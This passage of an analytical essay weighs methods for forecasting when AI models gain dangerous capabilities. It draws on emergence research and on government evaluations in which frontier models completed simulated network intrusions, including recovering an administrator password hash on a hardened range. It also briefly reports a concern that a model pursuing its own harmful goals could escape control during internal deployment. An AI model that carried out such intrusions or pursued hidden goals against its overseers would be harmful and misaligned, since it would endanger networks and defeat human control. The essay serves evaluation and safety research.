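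In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach to coding tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of many agents, then trained a formula to predict that difficulty from features of the task, including its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution. Some features were a language model's ratings of the task, such as how much specialised knowledge it requires, and others were numerical summaries of the text.

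Both teams report a score called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The two sets of scores look similar but are not comparable. As *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) explains, if the test includes strong and weak agents, a predictor can score well just by giving the strong agents higher chances of success. On the paper's data, a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715.

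Zhou and colleagues trained and tested a separate predictor for each AI model, so a predictor without information about the question would score 0.5. In the table, the "no task information" predictor uses only the average performance of each model or agent. The last column shows the score when researchers estimate difficulty from the results themselves, which is the best score that a predicted difficulty could be expected to reach.

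| Method and test | No task information | Predicted from the task | Estimated from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, questions like those in training | 0.50 | 0.84 | – |
| Rubrics, new kinds of task | 0.50 | 0.81 | – |
| Rubrics, new benchmarks | 0.50 | 0.75 | – |
| Features, new tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.95 |
| Features, SWE-bench Pro as a new benchmark | 0.57 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.91 |
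| Features, GSO as a new benchmark | 0.64 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.91 |

A task's contents carry some information about its difficulty, but the predictions get worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. The results on new benchmarks are the relevant ones for forecasting dangerous capabilities, because an unsolved task that tests such a capability will usually differ from the tasks in the training data. Ge and colleagues describe such predictions as a coarse first estimate. Their method also benefits from a reference solution, which evaluators may not have for a task that no one has completed.

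Krsteski and Meyer measured how well predictors rank tasks by difficulty, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. They assembled results for 5,230 agent tasks from 17 benchmarks. A language model wrote out its reasoning about each task without attempting it, and smaller open models then processed that text. The smaller models' uncertainty about each next word was the most useful single kind of feature. The full set of features used about 1/25 of the tokens that ten real attempts per task would have needed.

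The predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the estimated ones when the training data included tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it did not. The length of the task description alone had a correlation of about 0.1. If these behave like ordinary correlations, knowing the features narrows the range of likely difficulties by about 8% in the first case and less than 3% in the second. Krsteski and Meyer think the predictions could be useful for ranking new candidate tasks for an existing benchmark, but narrowing the range by less than 3% is almost no help in predicting when a particular unsolved task will be solved.

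All these predictors are especially weak on the hardest tasks. Zhou and colleagues had very few extremely difficult questions, and their best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. The top level has no upper limit, so a task slightly beyond today's models and one far beyond them could both be rated "5 or above". Their prediction program, a random forest, averages the outcomes of similar training examples, so it would predict about the same pass rate for a task harder than any in its training data as for the hardest ones in that data.

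The feature-based methods have a further problem with unsolved tasks. Both teams trained their predictors on difficulties estimated by IRT models with priors, and Krsteski and Meyer also tested theirs against such estimates. When every agent failed a task, the prior largely determined its estimated difficulty, so a predictor could match that estimate perfectly and still be wrong about how hard the task is.

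Predicted difficulty may be more useful for finding faulty tasks. Krsteski and Meyer looked for tasks that were much harder than their features suggested, and say that such gaps can point to tasks that are impossible or wrongly scored. If a dangerous task's features suggest moderate difficulty but every model fails it, evaluators should check the test before drawing conclusions about the models.

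### Combining an outside estimate with the failures

A forecaster can combine an outside estimate of difficulty with the test results by using the estimate as the prior and multiplying it by the likelihood of the observed failures. Suppose the time humans take on the dangerous task suggests a difficulty of 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the newest model, with an ability of 0, fails the task ten times. At a discrimination of 1.5, these failures raise the mean difficulty estimate to about 2.5 and reduce the standard deviation to about 0.8. If ability rises by one unit a year, the model's successors would most likely reach a 50% pass rate one to four years later.

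This range is wide, but unlike a default prior centred on the average task, it rests on some evidence about the task itself. Repeated failures can correct an outside estimate of difficulty that is too low, but they will seem to confirm one that is too high. Suppose the human times suggest a difficulty of 6 but the true value is 2, which gives the model a pass rate of 4.7%. The model would still fail ten times in a row 62% of the time, and the forecast would put the 50% date four years too late.

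## The view that some capabilities arrive without warning in the scores

A forecast from easier tasks assumes that the hard task requires more of an ability that models already have. Sceptics doubt this for some capabilities because they think an ability can depend on a mechanism inside the model that training either builds or doesn't. Until the mechanism exists, the model lacks the ability entirely, so finer scoring or more attempts may not show any improvement.

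The best-known example is completing a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes how language models learn this. Early in training, they predict from how common each token is, and having seen A B before does not help them. Between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, they form "induction heads". These are attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to draw on) that find the earlier A B and copy what came next. The ability appears in the same narrow window. When researchers built part of the mechanism into the model's design, the ability appeared earlier, and even single-layer models acquired it, which they otherwise never do.

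Sometimes a model is too small to solve a task at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper concludes that emergent abilities "are not a mirage", and its result is a sound argument against the claim that every jump in scores comes from the metric. But the minimum depends on the difficulty, so easier versions of the task could still give some warning.

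### The 2022 definition and its later history

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance, so they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could add and subtract three-digit numbers only at 13 billion parameters or more, and four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion.

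One case shows how researchers can misread a floor score. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much training compute.

Wei and colleagues were already cautious about metrics. On six tasks, the probability that small models gave to correct answers rose with scale while their accuracy stayed near random. This is evidence for using finer scores, but the researchers said they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise.

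*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys later work on the idea. The 2022 definition is still the most widely used, and researchers still report the pattern it describes. They have largely stopped assuming that model size alone sets the threshold, since some abilities track training loss more closely. Many also think a sudden rise in accuracy is not enough evidence, partly because of the argument that the metric can create it. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter definition by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires evidence of an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue have never been tested for such a mechanism.

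According to the survey, partial credit does not settle the dispute. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong, so a metric that counts correct digits gives it most of the credit even though the answer is off by 7,000.

A sudden rise can also be more predictable than it looks. Berti and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition, in which accuracy was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. But the last step was by far the largest increase in size. A straight line through the first two results, with the log odds of success plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have forecast about 99% for the largest model. That forecast is too high, but it uses scores that had already begun to rise, and the difficulty is in predicting when the rise will begin.

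### Same size, different outcome

The threshold may be partly random. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices in training, such as the initial parameters. The training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40, so the models had to learn a method that extends to longer sums.

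The smallest models all failed the test. Models of the same size split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group once they had three layers in one series, and once they had two attention heads per layer in another. As the models grew further, the average score and the share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually, but the most common score stayed low for longer and then jumped. A developer who trained one model of each size could therefore easily have mistaken the jump for the point at which the task first became learnable.

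Zhao and colleagues also trained 250 models of each size to count. Depending on which model they picked at each size, they could draw a curve that jumped or one that rose almost in a straight line. When they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure for the addition models (the model's largest error on any token of the answer), the models still fell into the two groups.

Hundreds of full training runs of larger language models would have cost too much, so the researchers approximated them. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and reset each copy's last attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained the copies on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group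 of copies scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10% questions.

Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so much of the jump came from learning the answer format. The jump is therefore weak evidence that knowledge arrives suddenly. A third experiment, on English grammar, avoids this problem. Models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule, which was based on sentence structure, and a false rule based on word order. Most of the three-layer models scored around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the false rule.

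### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it starts to succeed. They used Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and checkpoints from throughout training. In one task, the model saw a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, which it had to supply.

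All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task by the end of training. Some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the random seed. The probability a model gave to the correct digit stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the 143,000 training steps, copies were saved 1,000 steps apart.

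The researchers then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. This restored most of the later performance. Some of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and others to copy from the earlier string, and the model needed both kinds. Results were similar for three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people received something.

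This is good evidence that the missing attention patterns were holding the models back, but weaker evidence that no score could have given a warning. That is because Baherwani and colleagues describe the probability of the correct token, and its logarithm could have risen a lot while the probability was still very small.

In artificial tasks, the researchers could control how hard the attention pattern was to find. One task required models to compute each output bit from a particular subset of the input bits. With 8 input bits, models could learn any pattern, but with 32 they learned almost none within 10,000 steps. In another task, models made no progress in 10,000 steps when each state had 512 cells, and a developer watching the training loss would have seen it stay flat. The models began learning almost at once when the researchers pushed their attention towards the right cells.

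Researchers disagree about how much seeds matter in ordinary language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds. The disagreement may come from what each team measured. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested a single example per task, and found that a model could learn different examples of the same task at different times. A benchmark that averages many examples would smooth out those jumps.

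Timing can also vary only modestly between runs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds all learned to continue repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Their behaviour improved gradually before the jump, but this improvement had almost no correlation with when the jump came (−0.03). An internal precursor did predict the timing.

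### Forecasting the probability of a jump

Averages over many seeds can look smooth even if every model either fails completely or succeeds. In this example, a model scores 90% if it has learned a task and 0% if it has not, and larger models are more likely to learn it. A developer trains one model of each size, and the outcomes are independent. The last column gives the chance that the developer's first success comes at that size.

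| Size | Chance that a model learns the task | Average score over many seeds | Most common score | Chance of the developer's first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 27% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 24% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 13% |

The average rises fairly evenly, although no single model scores near 9% or 54%. The most common score jumps at the fourth size. The developer could see the first success at any of the five sizes, and there is a 3% chance of seeing none.

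A forecaster who knew the second column could give a useful forecast before any of these models existed, such as a 60% chance that at least one of the first three would learn the task, but could not say which model would learn it first. The jump would surprise anyone who watched only the scores, but the forecast could still be well calibrated.

More attempts with the same model would not help to estimate these chances. A model that has not learned the task fails every time, so 10,000 attempts provide only one observation of the training process. To detect a 10% chance of learning with 95% confidence, the developer would have to train about 30 models of the smallest size. Zhao and colleagues could train 200 addition models per size because each run took no more than six hours on a single graphics processor. Training the largest models that many times would be far too expensive, so a developer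 would have to estimate the chances from small ones.

Comparing models from many developers is cheaper, but it can hide jumps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, which found no sharp transition with model size on any of 12 benchmarks. Sharp transitions may be rare, but curves fitted to thousands of different models would probably look gradual even if many individual models had jumped.

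### Why precursors offer no guarantee

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are sceptical for a different reason. A developer who relies on precursors must assume that they exist, that evaluators can measure them, and that evaluators will notice them before the dangerous capability arrives. They say this can fail if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than the interval between tests, or if both appear at once because they have a common cause.

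More training can close the gap, but so can better algorithms, which can produce a stronger model with the same compute, and better elicitation, which can improve the precursor and the dangerous capability together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example of elicitation, in which models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. The report also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

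Barnett and Thiergart think that if the danger is misuse, thorough tests after training could still catch a sudden new capability before release, provided nobody steals the model first. These tests may come too late for a model that pursues harmful goals of its own, because training it and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control.

They conclude that a positive test result can show "the latest point at which action must be taken", but that developers and governments should take precautions without waiting for one. They also say test results should not be the main basis for policy. They would keep the tests and set conservative red lines. Developers would commit to halting development when a model crosses one, until they can make a principled case for safety. They also recommend stronger security and outside audits with the same access that developers have, but admit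 they have no adequate answer to how to ensure safety.

This argument is a persuasive reason not to treat a missing precursor as proof of safety. It does not show how often precursors fail to appear, which affects how much weight they deserve. A warning that came before four out of five dangerous capabilities would be valuable, even though no safety plan could rely on it alone.

### Reinforcement learning and component skills

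A jump can also occur without any new mechanism. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers, and training makes correct attempts more likely. A model that never solves a problem earns no reward on that problem and learns nothing from it directly. Wang and colleagues, who described the multiplicative barrier, argue that this training can still make such problems solvable by making the individual steps more reliable.

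They tested this with four artificial symbol systems, including simplified versions of an Enigma machine and a Rubik's cube. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with up to 12 billion parameters, trained for 100 rounds on problems that required one operation. The models then attempted 800 problems that required two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a pass rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average pass rate within that 22.6% was about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

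As with the ten-step task in the first section, the final score would have given no warning, but an evaluator could have seen the individual steps improve. This kind of jump is therefore another reason to score parts of a task.

Improvement in the steps was far from enough, and more than three quarters of the problems that had scored zero stayed below a 12.5% pass rate. Training also made the models, especially the Llama and Gemma models, worse at some single steps even as their overall performance improved, so a developer can't assume that a model will keep a precursor skill once it has it.

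### From small models to long agent tasks

The evidence for sudden, random jumps comes from models far smaller than those developers test for dangerous capabilities. The largest model in the experiments with random seeds had 1.5 billion parameters, and most were much smaller. The tasks required a single token or a short answer. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

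Larger models also learned these simple tasks more reliably, so the strongest current models almost certainly have the basic mechanisms studied in these experiments. If the same pattern applies to harder abilities, chance will matter most in models that are only just large enough to learn them, which are also the models where a dangerous capability would first appear.

A long agent task draws on many abilities. If a model learns each one suddenly but at a different time, the total number it has learned can still rise smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues favour this explanation for why training loss falls smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. Partial credit on a long task could rise smoothly for the same reason, but full success would still require the last missing ability.

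Suppose an attack requires ten abilities, and a model of a given size has a 90% chance of learning each one, independently of the others. About 35% of such models would have all ten, and about 39% would lack exactly one. A model that lacks one would fail every attempt at the whole attack. It could still get nearly full partial credit if the missing ability is for the final step, but might get almost none if it is for the first. A forecaster could not tell from either score whether the next model will have the missing ability.

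Real agents may do better than this example suggests because they can often work around a weakness, for instance by using a tool or choosing another route. But agents also work with very long contexts, and in the artificial tasks above, attention patterns were harder to learn as the context grew. None of these experiments measured how much either effect matters for long agent tasks.

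## Whether progress on parts leads to success on the whole

Supporters of finer scoring expect rising partial credit to show that models are getting closer to completing a task, while sceptics argue that one missing ability can stop a model from finishing however much partial credit it earns. Testing this requires a task that every model once failed, partial scores from that period, and a model that later succeeded. AISI's two simulated cyberattacks meet these conditions, because AISI published how many steps models had completed in each before any model had finished either.

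### Two attacks scored in steps

The simulated company network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network), and the agent starts with access to it. AISI planted a route for the agent to find, and the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. According to The Decoder, an AISI chart groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps.

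AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

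Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no plateau. The 10-million-token results are the natural choice for measuring a trend over time, because AISI did not run its oldest models with larger budgets.

### The forecast an analyst could have made

An analyst in February 2026 could have drawn a straight line through the first and last of these averages, which rose 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 steps a month. At that rate, models would need another 49 months to gain the remaining 22.2 steps and would average all 32 in about March 2030.

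Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, on 7 April 2026. The forecast was wrong by almost four years.

The analyst could reasonably have started from the 100-million-token average, which was 16 steps for Opus 4.6, or from the best single run. The analyst could also reasonably have assumed growth by a constant percentage, since the 10-million-token average had multiplied by 5.8 in 18 months. The table applies both growth rates, taken from the 10-million-token averages, to each starting point.

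| Starting point in February 2026 | Time to 32 steps, straight line | Time to 32 steps, constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average at 10 million tokens (9.8 steps) | 4.1 years | 12 months |
| Average at 100 million tokens (16 steps) | 3.0 years | 7 months |
| Best single run (22 steps) | 1.9 years | 4 months |

All six forecasts are too late, though the last is off by only about two months. The analyst would have had little reason to prefer that one, because percentage growth can't continue for long in a score with a maximum of 32, and nobody had shown that the best run grows at the same rate as the average. The forecasts range from four months to four years, which is of little use to someone deciding when to have safeguards ready.

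### Why the straight line was late

The largest error was using an average of 32 steps as the target. A model reaches that average only if every attempt succeeds, but the first completion takes just one successful attempt. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps when it first completed the attack. Even the strongest models that AISI and its American counterpart had tested by the summer of 2026 averaged 28.5.

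Mythos Preview also had a larger budget of up to 100 million tokens, while the straight line was based on attempts with 10 million. The larger budget added about six steps for Opus 4.6, as many as 14 months of new models would add if the straight line held. An attacker can get that increase by paying for more tokens, without waiting for a new model or having any particular technical skill.

The steps also vary in difficulty, but this should have made the forecast too early. The best run's 22 steps covered about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers then thought an expert would need (AISI later estimated 20 hours). Those steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, compared with 48 minutes for each of the last ten. An analyst who allowed for this difference would have expected progress to slow near the end and would probably have forecast an even later date.

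The later steps came quickly anyway, partly because of how success compounds along a chain. If a model passes each step with probability *q*, and a failed step ends the attempt, the average number of steps completed is

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*³² = *q*(1 − *q*³²) / (1 − *q*)

At *q* = 90%, the average is 8.7 steps and the model completes the attack 3% of the time. At 95%, the average is 15 steps and the completion rate is 19%. At 98%, the average is 23 steps and the model completes the attack more than half the time. A small gain in reliability applies to every step, including those the weaker model rarely reached.

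On this simple model, at least one completion in ten attempts becomes more likely than not at an average of only 10.6 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a completion rate of 22% and a 91% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but it had none. The compounding rule would therefore have forecast success one model too early, and the straight line would have forecast it almost four years too late.

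### Average steps and completions

Results for later models allow a direct comparison of partial scores with completions. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. The last row of the table assumes that the reported average of 28.5 steps covers those two models.

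| Model | Average steps | Completed attempts | Average steps in failed attempts | Completion rate if all steps were equally reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 18 | 46% |
| Two strongest US models | 28.5 | 13 of 20 | 22 | 80% |

Models that completed more steps on average also finished the whole attack more often, as supporters of finer scoring would expect. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern. The Decoder puts its average at about 22 steps, the same as Mythos Preview's, and AISI reported in May that the model had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

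But part of this agreement is automatic, because every completed attempt adds 32 steps to the total. If *c* is the share of attempts that succeed and *f* is the average number of steps in those that fail, then

average steps = 32*c* + *f*(1 − *c*)

The average rises with *c* even if failed attempts get no further than before. This accounts for most of the six-step rise in the overall average from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's ten, though this somewhat understates its progress because its best attempts succeeded and so are left out. Kimi K3 completed the attack and Opus 4.6 did not, even though Kimi K3's failed attempts stopped slightly earlier, but with ten attempts each, that could easily be luck.

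Before the first success, a forecaster has only failed attempts to work with, and in these results failed attempts provide a much weaker signal than the overall averages.

The last column is too high in every row. Chance could explain any single gap, but the consistent direction of the gaps suggests that some steps are much harder than others and that many attempts end at the same few steps.

Two models can perform equally well early in an attack and then diverge at a single step. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, about a third of the way through the attack, and then stalled.

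AISI found a similar gap when it tested skills separately. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but on the long simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI regards the comparison on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also cautions that it can't tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because one step is beyond its hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. This matters for forecasting because better hacking skill would remove the first obstacle but might do little about the second. In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that models often have the second problem, doing well on individual tasks but failing when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

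A model can also earn substantial partial credit without ever completing the final step. UK AISI and CAISI also ran ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. An agent earns credit for milestones, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but reached the final milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on 20, on average. Kimi K3 still outscored GLM-5.2, which got 24%, so the milestones did distinguish between weaker models.

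### The industrial control system

The step counts gave even less warning for Cooling Tower. The steepest line an analyst could have drawn, from zero in August 2024 to 1.4 steps in February 2026, would not have reached seven steps until 2032. But by May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

The compounding rule gives a somewhat better forecast here. An average of 1.3 steps out of seven implies a success rate of about 57% per step and a completion rate of 2%. Ten attempts would then have an 18% chance of at least one completion, so an analyst who used this rule would at least have treated an early completion as possible. To complete the attack 30% of the time, a model would need to pass each step about 84% of the time. Rising from 57% to 84% in a few months is a large improvement, but far smaller than the change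 in the final score suggests.

Another explanation is that a single early obstacle held back the first version of Mythos Preview, which got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. A model that lacks one early skill gets much the same step count as a model that lacks them all. A newer version that gets past the obstacle may already be able to do most of the later steps. AISI could check this by starting agents at points beyond the obstacle and measuring the later steps separately. Like the analysis by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, this test would assume that a prepared start is no harder than one the agent reaches by itself.

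The two Mythos Preview results came from different versions of the same model. AISI points out that capability can jump notably without a new release. A forecaster who counts only named models would record both results as a single data point and miss the change between them.

### From no completions to every completion

AISI has since built harder ranges, of which Zero Energy is the hardest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, while two newer OpenAI models solved it in every run that finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Applying the zero-success formula to failures instead of successes puts the pass rates above 76% and 78% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the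 unfinished runs stopped for reasons unrelated to how well they were going.

AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, and its chief executive wrote that AISI had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate use, management and research. The agent starts without login details, and its only objective is to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens, within the budget AISI used for The Last Ones.

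A network without a planted route has no fixed list of steps to count. Evaluators could still define milestones, such as taking control of a first internal server, but an agent might reach the objective without meeting them. On AISI's range, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. A checklist that included those machines would have underrated attempts that were about to succeed. The misconfiguration also made the range easier than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

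AISI also saw behaviour it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This gives only limited support to the sceptics, who expect a new ability to make a task possible all at once, because the earlier ranges had planted weaknesses and gave models less reason to behave this way.

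Another score stayed at zero between the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware in four tiers of difficulty.

| FrontierCyber tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, average success rose from 27% to 59%. Both models scored zero on the Elite tier, even though the newer one was much better at everything below it. A forecaster who saw these gains might have predicted a first success on both Zero Energy and the Elite challenges, but so far only Zero Energy has had one.

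### The probability of particular wrong answers

Likelihood scoring does not depend on a list of steps, but its scores also have to be converted into success rates. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied that conversion for multiple-choice questions, where it is easiest to examine, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They used five families of open models, including Pythia, and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a model's score followed the compute used to train it.

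They began with the log-likelihood of the correct answer and turned it into accuracy in stages. The first stage converts the log-likelihood into a probability. The second divides that probability by the total for all the listed options:

share = *p*(correct) / (*p*(option 1) + *p*(option 2) + … )

The last stage marks the question as correct if the right option has the largest share.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between the correct answer's log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for the listed options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. The Brier score, which is calculated from these normalized probabilities, correlated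 with compute about as well as they did, and accuracy correlated less strongly. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

Most of the damage therefore came at the second stage, when the wrong answers entered the calculation. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it divides the other 60% equally among the three wrong answers (20% each), but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them, even though the right answer has the same probability in both cases.

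The wrong answers can also change from one model to the next. In this invented example, the probability of the right answer doubles with each model, so its log-likelihood rises in a straight line. The probabilities do not add up to 100% because the model could also write something not on the list.

| Model | Right answer | Most likely wrong answer | Other two wrong answers, together | Share for the right answer | Result |
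|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.8% | 1% | 36% | Correct |
| Second | 2% | 3% | 1% | 33% | Wrong |
| Third | 4% | 7% | 1% | 33% | Wrong |
| Fourth | 8% | 6% | 2% | 50% | Correct |

The second and third models answer incorrectly because the probability of one tempting wrong answer rose faster than the probability of the right one. A forecaster who tracked only the right answer's probability would see steady improvement and could not predict these failures.

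Moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result on a question, and averaging over many questions does not necessarily cancel out these changes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute grows, since a better model learns what a plausible answer looks like. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question, but leave open whether such trends could be extrapolated accurately.

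The probability that models give to wrong answers may also explain why Du and colleagues saw no early improvement in the Brier score, which, like accuracy, depends on that probability.

The mechanism matters less when a model writes its own answer and the evaluator samples many attempts. The pass rate is then the total probability of all the correct answers, regardless of how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong ones. If the model always writes its most likely answer, the most likely wrong answer matters again. Agents could face a similar problem at each step of an attack, when a likely but useless action competes with the right one. The DeepRed agents that kept searching for a flag without trying to gain administrator access may be an example. Nobody has measured how much this affects the link between likelihoods and success on long attacks.

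### Evidence that parts predict the whole

To show that partial progress predicts success, researchers would need to find a relationship between the two on some tasks and show that it holds on others. They would first choose a partial score, such as step counts, checklist items or likelihoods, and use tasks that models already complete to estimate how often each value of that score goes with success. They would then publish forecasts for new tasks before any model had finished them, keeping the scoring rule and token budget unchanged.

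The two AISI ranges allow a rough version of this test, and the relationship between partial progress and completion does not carry over well from one to the other. On The Last Ones, the best model before the first completion averaged half the steps. On Cooling Tower, the last averages AISI published before the first completion were about a fifth of the steps. A forecast for Cooling Tower based on The Last Ones would have put success much further away than it was. The comparison is partly unfair because it lacks an average for the version of Mythos Preview that got stuck on Cooling Tower in April, which may have been much higher.

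Within a single range, researchers could use the early part of each run to predict how it ends, which would avoid counting successes as partial progress. For instance, they could record how far an agent had got after 10 million tokens and forecast whether it would finish within 100 million. GLM-5.2 started fast but stalled early, which suggests that such forecasts would often be wrong unless they also accounted for which steps remained.

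The new tasks would have to include some on which models keep scoring zero, like the Elite challenges, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as successful warnings. Researchers would also need many tasks, because a method that forecast ten out of ten correctly could still have a true accuracy as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for ten failures in a row.

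## Whether a difficulty scale holds beyond the tasks already solved

Supporters of difficulty ladders measure AI models on tasks that some models can do, then extend the scale to tasks that none can. This works only if the measure they use to rate tasks, such as the time humans take, has the same relationship to difficulty beyond the hardest solved task, and if ability keeps growing at the rate they assumed. Forecasters can't check either assumption in advance, but several of these scales are now old enough to compare with later results, and statisticians have reanalysed the best-known one, METR's, in detail.

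### One scale for 38 benchmarks

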